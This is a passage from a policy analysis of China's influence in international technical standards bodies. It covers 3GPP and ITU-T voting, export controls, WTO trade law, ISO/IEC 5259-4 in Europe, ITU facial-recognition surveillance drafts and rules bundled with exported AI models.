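The best-known case of Chinese companies voting together comes from a 3GPP meeting in Reno, Nevada, in 2016. Members were choosing 5G's error-correction codes, which let a phone recover data that arrives damaged. Huawei favoured polar code over the main alternative, low-density parity-check code. De La Bruyère quotes Du Chuanzhong of Nankai University, who wrote that almost all Chinese companies "coordinated tacitly" to support polar code for the control channel, which carries the signals that manage a connection. Du attributed this to nationalism.

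Huawei's supporters got its code adopted for the control channel, but the rival code went into the channels that carry users' data. Even this partial win required foreign companies to accept it. Du's word "tacitly" is also important because Chinese network operators buy a lot of equipment from Huawei and could have supported its code for commercial reasons, without anyone in Beijing asking them to.

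There is better evidence that Chinese participants were told how to vote at two later telecommunications meetings. Sheehan and Feldgoise cite a 2021 Wall Street Journal report that Chinese participants had to vote for Huawei's proposal, which they call a blatant violation of the rules and norms of standards bodies. De La Bruyère adds that when Nokia proposed a standard for fixed 5G connections at the ITU in February 2020, a minority coalition led by Chinese operators and equipment makers blocked it.

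Sheehan and Feldgoise say such cases are exceptions that tend to occur in bodies with government members, such as the ITU. The Reno vote doesn't fit that pattern, because 3GPP's voters are companies. If anything, a national bloc is more useful when companies vote, as the example of the ten Chinese companies showed.

None of these cases is about AI. In an SC 42 ballot, Chinese companies share one vote, so China would have to build a bloc with other countries. De La Bruyère thinks China's diplomacy helps it do so, and counts 98 standards cooperation agreements with 55 countries. Sheehan and Feldgoise are unimpressed by the many memorandums with countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Chinese standards experts themselves say these memorandums have "no substance".

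China's partnership with Germany is more serious. Since 2019 the two countries' standards bodies have had a joint group to build support and counter resistance in ISO. But Germany holds more ISO secretariats than any other country and has its own manufacturers' interests to protect, so it is unlikely to vote for a Chinese draft as a favour.

### What American industry reported

Anecdotes can't show how common manipulation is, so Congress asked the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to study China's influence, and NIST invited comments. *How U.S. Businesses View China's Growing Influence in Tech Standards* (Feldgoise and Sheehan, 2021) reviews the 15 comments submitted by private-sector organisations in the United States, most of them industry associations. Three of the organisations claimed that Chinese participants were exerting undue influence, and only one of the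 three described an actual incident.

This is the sceptics' best evidence on the question, but it is thin. Fifteen organisations chose to reply, and they covered every kind of technology, so the review reveals little about AI in particular. Sheehan and Feldgoise acknowledge that some may have kept quiet for fear of a backlash in China or an excessive reaction in Washington. But an association speaks for many companies and can report an incident without naming the one that complained, which should have made reporting easier. Private conversations with American standards professionals gave Sheehan and Feldgoise the same impression as the submissions, but they still call their conclusion tentative and want a wider survey.

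Most of the organisations that made submissions thought China's mobilisation threatened American companies' position in standards work, even without cheating. The Telecommunications Industry Association didn't consider misbehaviour widespread, but still advised the government to watch ITU-T closely.

### What keeps American companies away

Some of the American weakness has domestic causes. By one estimate in Feldgoise and Sheehan's review, a company spends $300,000 a year to have a single engineer draft proposals and travel to meetings. Large companies can afford this but many small ones can't, and Chinese government subsidies reduce this cost for their competitors.

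Export controls made matters worse by leaving Huawei with fewer American opponents in working groups. In May 2019 the US Department of Commerce put Huawei on a blacklist that restricts the sharing of technology. Many companies concluded that they could no longer discuss non-public technical information when a Huawei engineer was present, so they stopped attending working groups where Huawei was active. The department later exempted some standards work with Huawei, but ten of the 15 organisations told NIST that the exemption was too narrow. In September 2022 the department extended the exemption to other companies on the blacklist.

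Twelve of the 15 wanted the government to subsidise participation through grants or tax credits, which would benefit them financially. Sheehan and Feldgoise make the same recommendation for a different reason. They report that American and European standards experts expect the international system to collapse if governments shut China out. Adding American participants would dilute China's weight without that risk.

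De La Bruyère is more opposed to cooperation. She wants the United States and its allies to end bilateral standards work with the Chinese government and to bar Chinese organisations with military ties from their domestic standards bodies. But she too doubts that a tit-for-tat contest would succeed. She proposes a publicly funded organisation to develop Western proposals, and wants standards bodies to publish who proposed each standard, which would make claims like the figure of 78 much easier to check.

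Funding more American participation would have a different effect in each body. In 3GPP, each additional American company brings another vote. In SC 42, the United States would still have one vote out of 49, but it would have more people to write early drafts and argue over other countries' drafts. In ITU-T, Americans would at least be present to object within the four weeks allowed.

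## Whether Chinese-led standards are used once published

Most international standards are voluntary, so companies can ignore a bad one. Sheehan and Feldgoise consider this the most important protection against manipulation. When ISO's committee on shipping containers couldn't agree, it published several options and let the market choose. Many companies ignore ITU-T's standards altogether. Patrick Lozada of the Telecommunications Industry Association similarly argues that companies won't adopt a standard that isn't in their commercial interest, in DigiChina's *Chinese Involvement in International Technical Standards* (2021), a collection of short expert comments.

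Standards drafted inside China meet resistance too. In April 2026, experts from 50 organisations reviewed ten Chinese drafts on AI chips and computing. One set out a common way to program chips from different makers. That draft received overwhelmingly negative feedback because many large chip producers couldn't meet its requirements, according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026).

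The argument is weaker when a standard is good, because companies may gladly adopt it even though it also benefits China. It also assumes that companies are free to choose which standards to use, but a government can require a standard in a law or a contract.

### Toner's comparison of 5G with AI

Helen Toner, then director of strategy at CSET, argued in the DigiChina collection that people were generalising from 5G, which is unusual in four ways:

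- Phones and networks have to connect across borders, so opting out is very difficult.
- Earlier generations of mobile networks had settled where and how the standards would be written.
- The 5G standards only work as one coherent package.
- Chinese companies began with a clear technological lead.

Toner thought the technological lead was perhaps the most important of these, though even with it Huawei got its polar code into only part of 5G. She saw no precedent in AI for whose standards would prevail. She expected different bodies to standardise different parts of the field, so China would gain little by interfering with any one process. She also expected American and allied companies to be at least as strong as Chinese ones in most cases.

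Her example of opting out is now out of date. In 2021 Apple still used its own Lightning port on the iPhone, although most other smartphones were moving to USB-C. Apple could ignore USB-C only until the EU's law on charging ports took effect.

AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user by operating other software, now need shared protocols to work with other companies' agents. These protocols have more in common with mobile network standards than with ISO/IEC 42001. At a symposium in Beijing in April 2026, Alibaba reported on agent interoperability at the Internet Engineering Task Force, and the Chinese government is having a national series of standards on connecting agents translated for use abroad. Still, a developer can make an agent support two protocols much more cheaply than a manufacturer can put a second set of radio hardware in a phone.

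Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American ones. But Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, and developers around the world use them because they are cheap. Toner's comparison doesn't account for technology that spreads widely without being the best.

Toner's point about packages has held up better. SC 42 had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. A company can usually follow one of these standards without following the rest, so Toner's conclusion still fits most AI standards. Agent protocols are the most likely exception. She allowed for such exceptions when she advised Washington to look out for the few cases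 that resemble 5G.

### The route through trade law

World Trade Organization rules could help China turn a voluntary standard into a trade barrier. Suppose Chinese camera makers build to a domestic standard that their foreign rivals don't meet. If China simply made that standard compulsory, other governments could complain that China should have used an international standard, as the agreement on technical barriers to trade allows them to do.

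A Chinese company first takes a draft standard through ITU-T's fast procedure for technical standards, and China then makes it compulsory at home. Other governments can still complain, but China can reply that it has followed an international standard. Under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a regulation that follows an international standard for a legitimate purpose, such as safety, is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade unless the complainant proves otherwise.

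A company could try the same thing through ISO or the IEC, though ITU-T is the easiest of the three. *The geopolitics of digital standards* (Teleanu, 2021) notes that standards from all three are generally understood to be relevant under the agreement. The effect would be mainly inside China, because other countries don't have to regulate the product, and those that do can reject an international standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for their purpose.

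Sheehan and Feldgoise write that China has used international standards to cover up protectionism, but they don't name a standard that went through all these steps. Neither they nor Teleanu documents a case in AI.

China may not need international standards bodies to get its standards used abroad. In October 2025 it published a voluntary national standard for grading how well organisations manage AI risks, and the China Electronics Standardization Institute has announced pilot assessments in industries including finance and defence. SESEC expects state-affiliated and large private companies to start asking their European partners for such assessments, because voluntary Chinese standards have become conditions of market access before. If they do, European companies may already have done much of the work, because the Chinese standard draws partly on an international standard for AI risk management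 that Europe has also adopted.

### ISO/IEC 5259-4 in Europe

Fan Kefeng, deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, told People's Daily Overseas Edition that EU bodies had adopted ISO/IEC 5259-4, one of the 78 AI standards China claims to have led. He said it had become an important technical reference for assessing AI compliance in the EU. The standard describes how an organisation should manage the data it uses for machine learning, from planning and collection through labelling to disposal.

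Europe has adopted the standard. The European edition, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), records that the standards body CEN approved the text without modification on 18 May 2025. Standards organisations in 34 countries then had until November to make it a national standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it. But CEN is not an EU institution, and its members include the British, Swiss and Turkish standards organisations. It also did not single out the Chinese-led fourth part of the series. In Estonia, the first three parts took effect on the same day.

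The claim about compliance is much weaker. European standards bodies write "harmonised" standards at the European Commission's request to support a law. The Council of the EU explains that companies that follow one can presume they meet the matching requirements of the EU's AI Act. ISO/IEC 5259-4 doesn't appear to have this status. EVS, the Estonian standards body, lists "None" under directives or regulations in its catalogue entry for the standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

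For the Act's rules on data, Portail Qualité instead lists a technical report and two European drafts, one on dataset quality and one on bias. The dataset draft was still unfinished in July 2026. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* announced exceptional measures to have the Act's standards ready by the end of 2026.

Fan's statement isn't exactly false, because "reference" is a loose word. A company can use ISO/IEC 5259-4 to organise its data work, and the Europeans drafting the dataset standard may borrow from it. Davenport, head of the working group responsible, was still appealing for input on dataset governance in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. But the European committee has chosen to do some of its most important work alone. It declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly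 with ISO and the IEC because of "the specificities of the European context", according to the trade union body ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024).

The committee's chair met Chinese standards officials in Shanghai in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's (2026) account of the visit mentions possible cooperation on testing and governance, but not the use of any Chinese-led standard for compliance.

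Even if ISO/IEC 5259-4 gained legal force, China would find it hard to use as leverage. The standard covers general ways of organising work and specifies no services, platforms or tools, so a European company could follow it without buying anything from China.

### Contracts and the Belt and Road Initiative

A buyer has less choice when a standard comes with the financing. Tim Rühlig of the German Council on Foreign Relations warned in the DigiChina collection that package deals spread Chinese standards for critical infrastructure along the Belt and Road. He considers this one of the most effective forms of technological lock-in, because dependence on a supplier can turn into political dependence.

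Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, report that Chinese firms have invested or contracted more than $22 billion in digital infrastructure in 106 countries since 2017, including telecommunications networks and urban surveillance systems. That averages a little over $200 million per country. Wong and Fedasiuk don't say how much of the total involves AI or whether any of the contracts require Chinese standards.

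Sheehan and Feldgoise looked for documented cases of lock-in through standards in Belt and Road countries and found little beyond a handful of railways. They acknowledge that other cases may not have been publicized, which is plausible because outsiders seldom see the full terms of such deals. Even so, the claim about AI lacks a documented example.

The 2021 Outline calls for more cooperation on standards along the Belt and Road, but China's partners seem to have committed to little in the AI agreements so far. China has issued a joint declaration on AI standards with ministries in Cambodia and Laos and started a standardisation project with each country. It has also published foreign-language editions of 15 national standards, some in Khmer and Lao. Wong and Fedasiuk call the projects "joint AI standards", but People's Daily Overseas Edition doesn't report that either government requires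 a Chinese standard. A public tender that required bidders to meet one would be much better evidence of lock-in.

### Facial recognition at the ITU

The clearest test of whether Chinese firms can write political values into an AI standard took place at ITU-T. Its multimedia study group registered a project on face recognition in video surveillance in November 2017, according to ITU's *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017). The work became controversial two years later, when the Financial Times (FT) reported on leaked documents. South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards* repeats the FT's finding that ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and the state-owned China Telecom were among the companies proposing surveillance standards. Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) connected the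 proposals with China's persecution of the Uyghurs, which had helped its surveillance industry grow.

According to Teleanu, the examples in China Telecom's draft included searching for suspects, checking identities at hotels and railway stations, and tracking people who appeared often at certain places in a shopping mall. Under the draft, systems would have to store facial features in a searchable database and be able to compare every face in one image library with every face in another.

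Critics, especially in Europe, objected that such systems could detect race and skin colour and so make discrimination easier. They also complained that the draft didn't clearly forbid selling the biometric data. Others thought legislators, not engineers, should decide when the police may use face recognition.

In 2020, after several governments objected to the fast approval procedure, the study group moved the draft to the stricter one, which lets a single government block a text. In April 2021, 19 European states and the EU jointly proposed ending the project, and the United Kingdom separately asked for it to be deleted, according to a list of contributions from ITU (2021). The group agreed to stop work.

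Less conspicuous proposals did better. At the same meeting, the group completed three other standards on video surveillance (ITU, 2021) and began work on one for intelligent surveillance cameras that China Mobile, China Telecom and Huawei had proposed. The ITU published the camera standard in December 2022 as *Requirements for intelligent surveillance cameras in intelligent video surveillance systems*.

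A standard on recognising vehicles in surveillance footage reached the final comment stage in October 2025, according to ITU's *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2025). The standard's listed contact had also been an editor of the abandoned face recognition draft.

Teleanu counts 33 surveillance projects on ITU-T's agenda between 2017 and 2020 that were led by editors from Chinese organisations. By November 2021 the ITU had approved 15 and dropped two. One approved text from 2019 describes users searching large amounts of video for a person by face, clothing colour or body features, and another from that year lists face identification as an optional function.

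European governments stopped the draft they were watching, but parts of the same technology entered other ITU standards. This may make little practical difference, because manufacturers don't have to add an optional function. Face recognition also appears in standards outside the ITU. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Use of biometrics in video surveillance systems* (2024) covers matching faces against a watchlist in real time and estimating people's gender and age.

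These standards can spread Chinese values only if somebody adopts them. The Financial Times reported that developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy. Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses* quotes a source who says African states tend to go along with China and the ITU because they lack resources. Neither account names a government that has adopted one of the surveillance standards. The effect of adoption would also be hard to judge, because a government that buys Chinese cameras gets their functions whether or not the ITU has approved them.

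### Exported models and rules

Rules can also spread abroad with Chinese technology, without any committee voting on them. Wong and Fedasiuk consider bundling rules with exported infrastructure more consequential than China's work in international standards bodies, and they see a similar danger in open-weight models.

Part of Wong and Fedasiuk's argument is about how Chinese developers train these models. China's cybersecurity standards committee has a security requirement for generative AI, TC260-003, under which developers sample 4,000 items from each source of training data and blacklist the source if more than 200 of them (five percent) contain "illegal and negative" information. Wong and Fedasiuk write that DeepSeek's models refuse to discuss the events of 4 June 1989, when the army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests, and repeat official rhetoric about Taiwan. Removing the basic filters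 from a downloaded copy doesn't fully solve this, because the training data has already shaped the model.

Another worry is that other governments will copy the rules. A ministry might do so for convenience if Chinese consultants advise it and its data centres run on Huawei equipment. Chinese models would then comply from the start, while an American company would have to build a special version, leave the market or suppress answers that Beijing dislikes.

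The argument about models seriously weakens the sceptics' case. People choose a model for its price and abilities and may not notice its political slant, so the freedom to reject a bad standard gives them little protection. But a company can download a Chinese model without adopting a Chinese standard. It doesn't have to screen its own data under TC260-003, and it can retrain or replace the model. Developers tend to stay with tools they know, but replacing a model is usually far cheaper than replacing a mobile network.

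Wong and Fedasiuk's argument that other governments will copy Chinese standards is still a prediction. They name no country that has copied TC260-003, and they concede that Chinese engagement may have been "more performative than substantive". Their example of Apple delaying features in Europe because of EU digital rules shows that regulation can keep American products out of a market, but the EU wrote those rules itself rather than copying China's.

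Chinese AI companies still have trouble meeting other countries' standards. Huawei, Alibaba, SenseTime and others discussed the problem with government officials at the April 2026 symposium in Beijing. The difficulties SESEC lists include gaps in alignment with international standards and a weak ability to adapt to foreign rules. Sun Wei, an official at China's market regulator, told People's Daily Overseas Edition that companies still face many difficulties with certification and trade because regulations and standards differ between countries.

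This would be surprising if Chinese standards already prevailed in the markets these companies want to enter. But neither account specifies the markets where companies have trouble, and a company that struggles to get certified in Germany may have no difficulty in Laos.
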